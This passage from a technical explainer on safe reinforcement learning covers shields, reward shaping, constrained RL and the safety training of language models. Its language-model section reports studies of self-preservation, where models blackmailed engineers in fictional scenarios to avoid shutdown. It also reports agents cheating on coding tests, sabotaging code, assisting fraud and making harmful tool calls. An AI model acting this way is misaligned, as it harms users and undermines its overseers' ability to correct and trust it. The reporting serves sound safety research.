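Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for every rule in a class they call infinite renewal properties, provided that a program can check whether a finite run obeys the rule and that doing nothing obeys it. An infinite run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. In the payment example, the sequence "pay, confirm, pay, confirm, …" obeys the rule again after each confirmation, so the automaton can then release what it has held back. If the confirmations stop after some payment,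 only finitely many beginnings obey the rule, and the automaton never releases that payment. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

It doesn't include all of them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example that every resource a program opens must eventually be closed. The same difficulty arises if each payment needs its own confirmation and payments overlap:

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

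Every payment is eventually confirmed, so the infinite sequence obeys the rule. But from the first step on, at least one payment is always unconfirmed, so every non-empty finite prefix breaks the rule. An automaton that has to keep the actions in their original order can therefore never release any of them, and it blocks a run that the rule permits.

The method also requires that actions can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide not to send it. The reply cannot arrive until the email is actually sent. Time-dependent actions pose a similar problem, because delaying them may change their effect.

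### Tool calls that cannot be undone

Many tool calls made by language agents are of this kind. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. Before each call takes effect, the enforcer sees the proposed call and a record of the calls that have already taken effect. It must allow the call, block it or substitute another. It cannot delay a call and release it later.

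Ray proved that such an enforcer can be both sound and transparent for a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the enforcer's memory is sufficient to recognise which finite records are still permitted. (The only exception is a rule that no run satisfies.)

A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions. The enforcer keeps a running total for each recipient and day. With a cap of 500 and a total of 420, it allows a transfer of 80 and blocks one of 100. A blocked transfer leaves the total unchanged.

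One direction of the proof is simple. If the rule is a safety property and the enforcer can recognise permitted records, the enforcer blocks exactly the calls that would make the record forbidden. Every forbidden run contains such a call, so no forbidden run can occur, and permitted runs are unchanged because they contain no such calls.

The other direction works by contradiction. Suppose an enforcer is sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite run x whose every finite beginning can be extended to a permitted run. Let the agent propose the actions of x one by one. At each step, the record and the proposed action are the same as in some permitted run, where transparency requires the enforcer to allow the action. The enforcer has the same information in both cases, so it must allow the action here too. It therefore allows the whole of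 x, which is forbidden, and this contradicts the assumption that it is sound.

Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Here x is a payment followed by nothing. If the enforcer blocks the payment, it interferes with the permitted run "pay, confirm". If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the enforcer cannot reverse the payment. Substituting another action doesn't help, because a different action would alter the permitted run and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible. Randomizing doesn't help either, because a transparent enforcer must allow each action of x with probability one, and so it allows all of x with probability one.

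| Rule | Enforcer that must decide at once | Enforcer that can hold actions back |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to each recipient stay within a daily cap | Yes | Yes |
| No payment without an earlier confirmation | Yes | Yes |
| Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation | No | Yes |
| Every payment eventually gets its own confirmation, and payments may overlap | No | No, if the order must stay the same |

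Based on the second row, one practical solution is to require the confirmation before the payment. A designer can also change the tool so that "pay" only adds a payment to a queue, for a later step to release. This makes it possible to hold actions back again, but only for tools that the designer controls. There is no equivalent for an email that needs a reply.

Ray's soundness condition covers every stream of proposals, including those of an agent that changes its plans after a block. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the language model, just as a shield's guarantee does not depend on the robot's policy. An enforcer for rules about the agent's own calls can often work without an environment model, because a blocked call has no external effect and so blocking can never make the record forbidden. The warehouse robot's shield needs such a model because the robot may skid on a wet cell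 whatever the shield does. The enforcer must still correctly determine any facts a rule depends on, such as whether an email includes personal data, and classifiers sometimes get these wrong.

### Keeping the goal within reach

An enforcer can be sound and transparent while the agent achieves nothing. Suppose the courier's policy proposes the short route on every trip, and the enforcer blocks it each time without substituting the long one. There are no crashes, misses or false blocks, but the parcel never leaves the depot, because a transparent enforcer only lets permitted proposals through and this policy never makes one. Language agents can fail in a similar way. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which an enforcer blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

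A shield can at least prevent the agent from making success impossible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must eventually reach its destination. The shield blocks any action that would leave the battery too low to get there. Keeping enough charge is a safety property, so the shield can enforce it for every policy. But the drone may still circle until it has only just enough charge left, and if it can land and recharge, it can repeat this forever without reaching its destination.

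Proving that the drone arrives requires an assumption about the policy. The article suggests an epsilon-greedy agent, which usually takes the action it considers best but sometimes picks one at random. Such an agent will eventually try every permitted action, so it will eventually reach any goal that stays within reach. But the guarantee then depends on the policy, and reaching the goal can take a very long time. Suppose the warehouse robot has to get from A1 to C4, it picks a random permitted move 10% of the time, and its preferred move always leads away from the goal unless the shield leaves it no choice. The shield forces the move from A1 to B1. To follow the dry cells straight to C4, the robot then needs the right random move four times in a row, and the probability of that is 1 in 540,000. It will eventually arrive, but too slowly to be useful. If the designer turns off random moves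 after training, its arrival is no longer guaranteed.

Alternatively, the shield can push the agent towards the goal, but it is hard to decide when, because the agent might have gone there by itself a little later. There is a last moment at which the shield has to act to enforce a safety property, but not a liveness property without a deadline, so every intervention for the latter may be premature.

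*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) lets the user decide how strongly the shield intervenes. The shield works with policies that give a probability to each action, and it raises the probabilities of moves that would make progress towards the goal. The size of the increase depends on an adjustable setting. In the paper's demonstration, a factory robot collects rewards on a grid but also has to keep returning to certain cells. At a low setting, it mostly follows its original policy and returns now and then, but it returns more often at a high setting. The user can change the setting while the robot is running, for instance to send it to a charging station when the battery is nearly empty.

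This shield treats the policy as a black box and requires information only about which moves are possible, not how likely their results are. Anand and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low setting brings the expected reward as close as desired to what the robot could get without a shield. The proof assumes that the robot can get from any state where the goal is still achievable to any other such state. Otherwise, going to the goal even once might permanently cut the robot off from the best rewards.

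Sometimes the environment changes so that the original goal is no longer achievable. Georgescu (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a shield that detects when the environment violates the specification's assumptions and rewrites the specification while the agent is running, weakening the goals only when necessary. In tests on a mine-pump controller and the Atari game Seaquest, agents with this shield earned close to the best possible reward and complied fully with the logical rules. But the shield may have weakened those rules during the run, so full compliance does not necessarily mean that the agent achieved the designer's original goals.

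## Reward shaping: penalising unsafe behaviour during training

With reward shaping, the policy acts without an enforcer, so safety depends on which policy maximises the shaped reward and on whether training finds it.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Researchers mostly use shaping to speed up learning. An agent that earns a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so the designer adds small bonuses for progress. Badly chosen bonuses change the task. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

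Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Discounting aside, a move towards the goal earns a bonus and the move back costs the same amount. Over a whole run from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

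[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between those of the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If all final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the run started and not on what the agent did. Shaping then adds the same constant to the expected return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy optimal, unless there are further assumptions about the environment.

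Because of this result, potential-based shaping cannot keep the courier off the short route. If the depot has a potential of −5, both routes gain 5, and the short route stays ahead by 14.5 to 11. To penalise a crash, the designer would have to give the crashed state a potential such as −70, which breaks the condition on final states and turns the shaping into an ordinary penalty.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent with this kind of bonus learns exactly as if it had started with the potential Φ as its estimate of each state's value. A low potential near a hazard is therefore only an initial estimate, which the agent corrects with experience.

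Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested what this means for accidents. Their agents had to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and stepping into the lava ended the run with no reward. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Lava also ends the run, so it had to have a potential of 0 too. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Avoiding the lava was still optimal over a whole run, but untrained agents died more often:

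| Extra reward | Early runs ending in lava | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 76% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 53.3% | 61% |
| The same, but lower next to lava | 56.3% | 64% |
| Potential from shortest safe path | 28.9% | 93% |
| Bonus for approaching the goal, no charge for retreating | 7.7% | 0% |

The figures come from ten training runs per row, and "early" means the first 500,000 of 3 million steps. Lowering the potential next to the lava did not reduce deaths, because an agent got the deduction back when it left such a cell, even by stepping into the lava. In the last row, the reward had the same flaw as in the bicycle example, and agents moved back and forth collecting bonuses. They had the fewest deaths and no successes.

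Potential-based shaping can still help where the best policy is already safe, as the shortest-path row shows. But the courier's best policy is to take the short route every time, so a designer who wants different behaviour needs the kind of shaping that changes which policy is optimal.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose each crash gives the courier a reward of −c instead of 0. The short route then has an average reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05c = 9.5 − 0.05c, and the long route still gives 6. The two are equal at c = 70. Below 70, the best policy always takes the short route, and above 70 it never does. A penalty of 69 therefore prevents no crashes. No penalty makes a crash rate of 2% the single best choice, which is one reason penalties cannot replace the limits in the next section.

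The threshold depends on the crash rate. If the rate is p, the routes are equal at c = 4/p − 10. Suppose the designer believes that p is 5% and sets c to 75 to be on the safe side:

| True crash rate | Penalty needed | Short route's average reward at c = 75 | Best route | Resulting crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 150 | 7.875 | Short | 2.5% |
| 5% | 70 | 5.75 | Long | 0% |
| 10% | 30 | 1.5 | Long | 0% |

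If the designer has overestimated the danger by a factor of two, the courier takes the short route on every trip. That is the right choice if a penalty of 75 accurately reflects the harm of a crash, because crashes are rarer than the designer thought. But if the designer wanted to keep the courier off the short route, the penalty has failed. Underestimating the danger does no harm here, as long as the courier trains on the real streets.

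The error does matter if the courier trains in a simulator that contains it. If the simulated crash rate is 2.5% and the real one is 5%, the courier learns to take the short route. It then crashes twice as often as it did in training and earns 5.75 per trip, when the long route would have earned 6. An absolute shield would block the short route at either crash rate.

In the courier problem, a designer can calculate the threshold by hand. In larger problems, finding a suitable penalty usually takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in the position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give an example in which it took seven runs to find a penalty that made a neural network use only half of its parameters. They also point out that a penalty does not set a level of safety that anyone could check.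 Lowering the penalty relaxes the safety requirement, but looks like routine tuning.

One alternative is to choose a penalty large enough for any task in the same environment. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived such a value for tasks that always end and have no discounting. When the highest reward is not negative, the penalty has to exceed

(R_max − R_min) · D / C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D is the largest average number of steps that any policy takes to reach an ending. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending, and it shrinks as the environment becomes more random. If the penalty is larger than the formula's value, every optimal policy keeps the chance of an unsafe ending as low as possible, whatever the task rewards. For the courier, D is 1 and C is 0.05, so the formula gives 10 × 1 / 0.05 = 200.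 This is much more than 70 because the formula also covers cases such as a long route that earns no reward.

Delay raises the required penalty further if the agent discounts later rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that receives −K at every step after a violation, forever. If a violation can follow up to H steps after the action that made it unavoidable, safe actions are always better when

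K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K must exceed about 0.1 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and 151 for 500 steps.

These formulas need much of the information in a shield's environment model. To calculate C and D exactly, a designer would have to know how every policy performs from every state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent estimate the penalty from its own predictions of future reward. In random environments, the estimate grows as the agent enters unsafe states by accident.

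### What a penalty can and cannot teach

Penalties leave this uncertainty, but the designer does not have to write an environment model, and no check slows the agent down after release. Penalties are therefore practical where no usable model exists, as in conversation.

Learned caution can also extend beyond the events the designer listed. A neural network tends to respond similarly to similar inputs, so a warehouse robot that has learned to avoid an open stairwell may also avoid the edge of a loading dock. A shield whose specification mentions only the stairwell would not stop the robot from driving off the dock.

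But the agent learns this caution from accidents. In the lava experiment without shaping, 61% of runs in the first 50,000 steps ended in the lava, compared with about 2% at the end of training. With c = 75, the courier's short route is worse by only 0.25 per trip, while its reward varies between 10 and −75. The courier needs about 5,500 trips on that route, with around 275 crashes, before the typical error in its average reward falls to the size of that difference. With a penalty of 200, about 50 trips and two or three crashes are enough. However, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties lengthened training in a grid world with lava.

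Training in a simulator makes these accidents harmless, but safety then depends on how well the simulator matches the world. There is also no guarantee that the agent will choose safely in a state unlike those it encountered in training. The robot's network may or may not treat the loading dock like a stairwell, and the designer can find out only by testing.

An agent can also optimise the penalty as specified and still behave unsafely. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe a task where every step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also only 1, the best policy goes straight there, because that ends the run with the smallest total penalty. Rewarding safe behaviour at every step can create the opposite problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer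 runs or a delayed finish. A delivery robot that earned a bonus for each minute without a crash could maximise its reward by never delivering the parcel. If its only crash sensor were on the front bumper, it would also lose no reward for reversing into people.

Some designers combine reward shaping with runtime enforcement by penalising an agent whenever it triggers an enforcer. Later sections describe examples, including a study of 880 agents.

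### Training language models to be safe

Developers of language models rely heavily on rewards to make their models safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers also use rule-based rewards, where a grader scores each response against written criteria. If helpfulness and harmlessness both count towards one score, the model can trade one for the other, just as the courier trades crashes for fees. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a model that must never produce unsafe responses but produces a few because they make it slightly more helpful.

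This training does not carry over reliably from conversation to action. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, while the models in the scenarios acted through tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chats and varying the instructions made such misbehaviour much rarer, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

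In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the gap directly in five open-weight models. They wrote each of 384 harmful requests both as a plain chat message and as a request to a model with tools, such as a wire-transfer tool. They used fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was unsafe.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of these that led to an unsafe tool call |
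|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The low figure for Command R is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests with tools also named specific tools, so part of the gap may come from the wording. Adding safety reminders to the instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it.

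These models are fairly small or old, but stronger ones have the same weakness. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found it in every frontier model it tested. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them. Models sometimes refuse in writing and make the harmful tool call in the same turn, as happened with 33.6% of the harmful calls by open-weight models in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026).

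Better training examples can make good behaviour generalise further. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well, although it resembled the test far less. In most of these experiments, the model learned by imitating examples, but the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same scenarios.

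Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran the broadest test of rewards themselves in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to difficult conversations, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution about irreversible harm, and compared that model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour that other researchers or teams had built independently, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The improvement came from the rewards, because the same conversations produced no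 significant improvement when the researchers rewarded general helpfulness instead.

A score of 0.400 still leaves plenty of cheating, and attempts to instil good behaviour do not always generalise. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI changed its results on tests close to the training material, but had no measurable effect on tests where it acted as an agent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud when acting as agents.

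### Erosion by later training

Unlike a shield's guarantee, learned caution can erode when someone trains the policy further. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the damage spread. One model had received the training for beneficial traits, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

| Test (higher scores are better) | Loss without reinforcement learning | Loss after training for beneficial traits |
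|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical responses) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The training did little to protect the model's medical advice, which the fine-tuning targeted directly, but it limited the damage elsewhere. The comparison cannot show that the safety rewards were responsible, because any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change. The researchers acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary.

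A fairer comparison used hostile instructions instead of fine-tuning, on two models that had received equal amounts of training. A prompt telling the model to give poor medical guidance lowered the ordinary model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model trained for beneficial traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336.

Ordinary further training seems to do less harm. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their improved training data survived later reinforcement learning, and that alignment continued to improve. Neither result covers an attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals and can train it for as long as necessary.

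### The cost in refusals and capability

Jagadeesh and colleagues found no loss of capability from their training. Their model scored higher than the ordinary one on graduate-level science questions (76.2% against 71.5%) and on realistic software tasks (30.5% against 23.4%). Differences in competition mathematics and instruction following were too small to be conclusive. The training mixture contained 5% safety data, and the result may not hold for a larger share.

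The model with the new training refused more often. In everyday conversations, where requests seldom call for a refusal, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, though some of the extra refusals may have been justified. On the alignment tests, where many requests are harmful by design, the rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Refusals do not account for most of the improvement, however. When the researchers compared only cases where neither model had refused, the model with the new training still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

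Safety training can also leave legitimate tool use largely intact. *Before Retrieval Begins* fine-tuned models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved tools. In three combinations of model and training method, the refusals carried over partly to tool calls, and the models still made 94.9–99.0% of the legitimate calls they had made before fine-tuning. The method did not transfer cleanly to every model, and each result comes from a single training run.

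## Constrained reinforcement learning: a limit on expected harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets the acceptable crash rate, and training determines the penalty for each crash. When the designer sets the penalty instead, they control the crash rate only indirectly.

### The problem and its solution for the courier

If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost and d the limit, the problem in a constrained Markov decision process is to

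maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Each kind of harm can have its own cost and limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that, without discounting, J_c(π) is the probability of failure if a failure that ends the run has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Discounting can make J_c(π) much lower than this probability. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure after 500 steps adds only about 0.007 to the run's total cost.

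Suppose the courier may crash on at most 2% of its trips. Each extra trip by the short route raises both reward and risk, so the best policy crashes on exactly 2% of trips. It takes the short route 40% of the time and earns 7.4 per trip on average, like the mixture in the section on shields. Always taking the long route would stay within the limit but earn 1.4 less per trip than this policy, while always taking the short route would exceed the limit.

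The best policy has to randomise, which is common in constrained problems. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a classical result that every finite constrained problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. If the model is small and known, a linear program can find this policy, because reward and cost are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Without such a model, the agent must learn the policy by trial and error.

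### A penalty that adjusts during training

The usual training method combines the reward and the limit in a single formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The number λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The difference from reward shaping is that λ changes during training. After each round, the training program measures the cost and applies the update

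λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. For the courier this price is 70. Raising the limit by one percentage point would let it take the short route on another 20% of trips, which is worth 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7, or 70 × 0.01.

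Suppose the step size is 100, the multiplier has reached 68.5, and the courier learns the best response to each new value before the next update. The multiplier then repeats the same five values:

| Round | Multiplier | Best route | Crash rate | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 | Short | 5% | +3 |
| 2 | 71.5 | Long | 0% | −2 |
| 3 | 69.5 | Short | 5% | +3 |
| 4 | 72.5 | Long | 0% | −2 |
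| 5 | 70.5 | Long | 0% | −2 |

The courier takes the short route in two rounds out of five, so over the cycle it crashes on 2% of trips and earns 7.4. But each round's policy is wrong. If training stops after round 3, the company releases a courier that crashes on 5% of trips, and if it stops after round 4, the courier never takes the short route.

This method doesn't require the designer to know the crash rate. If the short route has a 10% chance of a crash, the courier takes it on 20% of trips on average. If the chance is 2.5%, the courier takes it on 80% of trips. The overall crash rate is 2% in both cases. As with a fixed penalty, an inaccurate simulator makes this less reliable. If the simulated crash rate on the short route is 2.5% and the true rate is 5%, the courier will crash on 4% of its trips.

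### Why no fixed penalty gives the same answer

As the previous section showed, the courier's best route switches at a penalty of 70 per crash. At any other penalty, one route beats every mixture of the two. At exactly 70, both routes and every mixture of them score 6, so the right mixture is among the best policies, but its score doesn't distinguish it from the others.

The Lagrangian still gives the highest reward achievable within the harm limit, but not which policy achieves it. Its maximum over all policies is smallest at λ = 70, where it equals 6 + 70 × 0.02 = 7.4. Optimisation theorists call the match between this minimum and the highest achievable reward a zero duality gap.

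*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with an agent that monitors two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at a midpoint between them, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. A policy that chooses between its two available moves with equal probability solves the task. Suppose the agent instead receives a reward of 1 for each step at the midpoint and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the midpoint every other step, which leaves too little time for at least one region. If either weight is above 1, it goes to the region with the larger weight and stays there. If both weights are 1, all policies score the same.

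Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best response to every value of the multiplier. After release, the update rule keeps adjusting the multiplier, which switches the agent between these responses. They proved that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that the reward is close to the best possible if the step size is small. In a test with four regions and different time requirements, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

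For the courier, each crash would raise the multiplier by 0.98η, and each trip without a crash would lower it by 0.02η, so the multiplier tracks how far the courier is over its limit. In the long run, the courier would make about 20 trips by the short route, with one crash, for every 30 by the long route. This method requires someone to measure crashes after release, and the limit holds only in the long run, so the courier could still crash several times in its first week.

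Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which a fixed penalty makes the correct answer score worse than other answers. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, and the correct answer is x = π/6. With a fixed penalty, the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x, and the minimum is always at one end of the range. If c = 1, both ends score 1, while the correct answer scores about 1.37. Basic Lagrangian training does not converge on this problem, but a version with a damped multiplier found the correct answer at every limit they tested.

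These results concern penalties on each unit of cost. Penalizing only the amount by which the average crash rate exceeds 2% would work for the courier, since any penalty above 70 per crash makes the 40% mixture the single best policy. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism. However, the excess depends on the whole policy, so the trainer cannot simply subtract it from the reward for an individual crash.

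Lagrangian training was also easier to tune in one of their experiments. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 fixed penalties across six orders of magnitude. None came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest while meeting the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to the training time in this experiment and 2% in another.

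They also accept that a penalty sometimes describes the problem better than a limit. If a crash hurts nobody and costs 50 to repair, a penalty of 50 is exactly right. The short route is then best, at 7.0 per trip, and a 2% crash limit would needlessly reduce this to 6.4.

### From constrained policy optimisation to smoother multipliers

Constrained policy optimisation, from 2017, was the first general-purpose method meant to keep neural-network policies close to the limit throughout training. As Kushwaha and colleagues describe it, each update looks only at policies similar to the current one and picks the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. The predictions can be wrong, but the cost of the new policy is at most

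d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected cost in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so the bound allows very large violations in long tasks. Wachi and colleagues list the method as having no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training.

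Each of these updates also takes a lot of computation. Lagrangian methods are simpler, and researchers soon added a multiplier to standard algorithms such as PPO, which is widely used and improves a policy in small steps. In the resulting method, PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier adjusts too late. It is still small when the agent first breaks the limit, and it stays high for some time after the agent has become safe. In the experiments of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a method of this type needed about 8,000 more training runs to change its behaviour after the multiplier passed the critical value. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that oscillation near the limit keeps most algorithms from finding a consistently safe policy.

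Since 2020, researchers have borrowed remedies from control engineering. A PID controller, used in thermostats and cruise control, also responds to the size of the current violation and whether it is growing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of unknown disturbances and includes the basic and PID updates as special cases. *CSPO* (2026) reports smaller oscillations in cost than Lagrangian methods and faster recovery after violations.

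One reason for the instability is that, for any given policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the cost is below the limit and as large as allowed if the cost is above it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this abrupt change with a smooth one. Their formula also gives more weight to the cost of high-scoring runs, so the penalty can start to rise before the average cost reaches the limit. On HASARD, a set of video-game tasks that agents play from screen images, their version of PPO scored higher than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping the average cost within the limit.

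### What an average leaves open

A courier that crashes on 2% of deliveries meets its limit, but its chance of crashing at least once in 100 deliveries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The limit also allows harm to be unevenly distributed. If deliveries are split equally between two districts, crash rates of 0% and 4% meet the limit, as do rates of 2% in both. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises a similar objection for agents with a budget for each request, since a limit on the average does not require any individual request to stay within its budget.

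Stricter limits take several forms:

- A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds some value.
- A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5%.
- An almost-sure cumulative limit caps the total cost of every run, with probability one.
- A state-wise limit applies to every single step, also with probability one.

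The differences become clear if the courier works in batches of 100 deliveries, with a new robot taking over after each crash:

| How the courier chooses | Reward per trip | Average crashes per batch | Chance of any crash | Average crashes in the worst 5% of batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route with 40% probability, drawn before each trip | 7.40 | 2.00 | 87% | 5.4 |
| Short route with 40% probability, drawn once for the whole batch | 7.40 | 2.00 | 40% | 8.9 |
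| Short route until the second crash, then long | 7.37 | 1.96 | 99% | 2.0 |
| Always the long route | 6.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.0 |

A limit of two expected crashes per batch does not distinguish between the first two policies. A chance constraint on having any crash favours drawing once per batch, while a CVaR limit favours drawing before each trip. A chance constraint can also encourage recklessness, because once a batch has had one crash, further crashes make no difference to the constraint. A courier that maximises reward would then take the short route for the rest of the batch.

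The third policy never has more than two crashes in a batch and loses only 0.03 per trip, but it must remember how many crashes have already happened. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) provides this memory by adding the accumulated cost to the state, and it penalises the agent when the total exceeds the cap. The paper proves that a large enough penalty makes the policy satisfy a chance constraint, and that an infinite one keeps every run below the cap.

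A state-wise limit of zero crashes lowers the courier's reward much more here, by 1.4 per trip, because it rules out the short route entirely. An absolute shield enforces the same requirement with the same loss of reward. Wachi and colleagues note that limits that must hold with probability one usually lead to lower rewards.

They also describe how to approximate a chance constraint with an ordinary limit on an expected value. The probability of at least one crash is never greater than the expected number of crashes, so a designer can keep the chance of any crash in 100 deliveries below 2% by limiting the expected number to 0.02. The courier may then take the short route on only 0.4% of trips, and its average reward falls to about 6.01.

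### Violations during and after training

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe-learning methods, and ordinary PPO for comparison, on eight simulated robot tasks with three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and repeated the training ten times. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policies had an average cost below 25 per episode.

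| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe, out of 24 task levels | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a multiplier with a PID controller | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
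| FOCOPS | Restricts how far each update can go | 83% | 6 |
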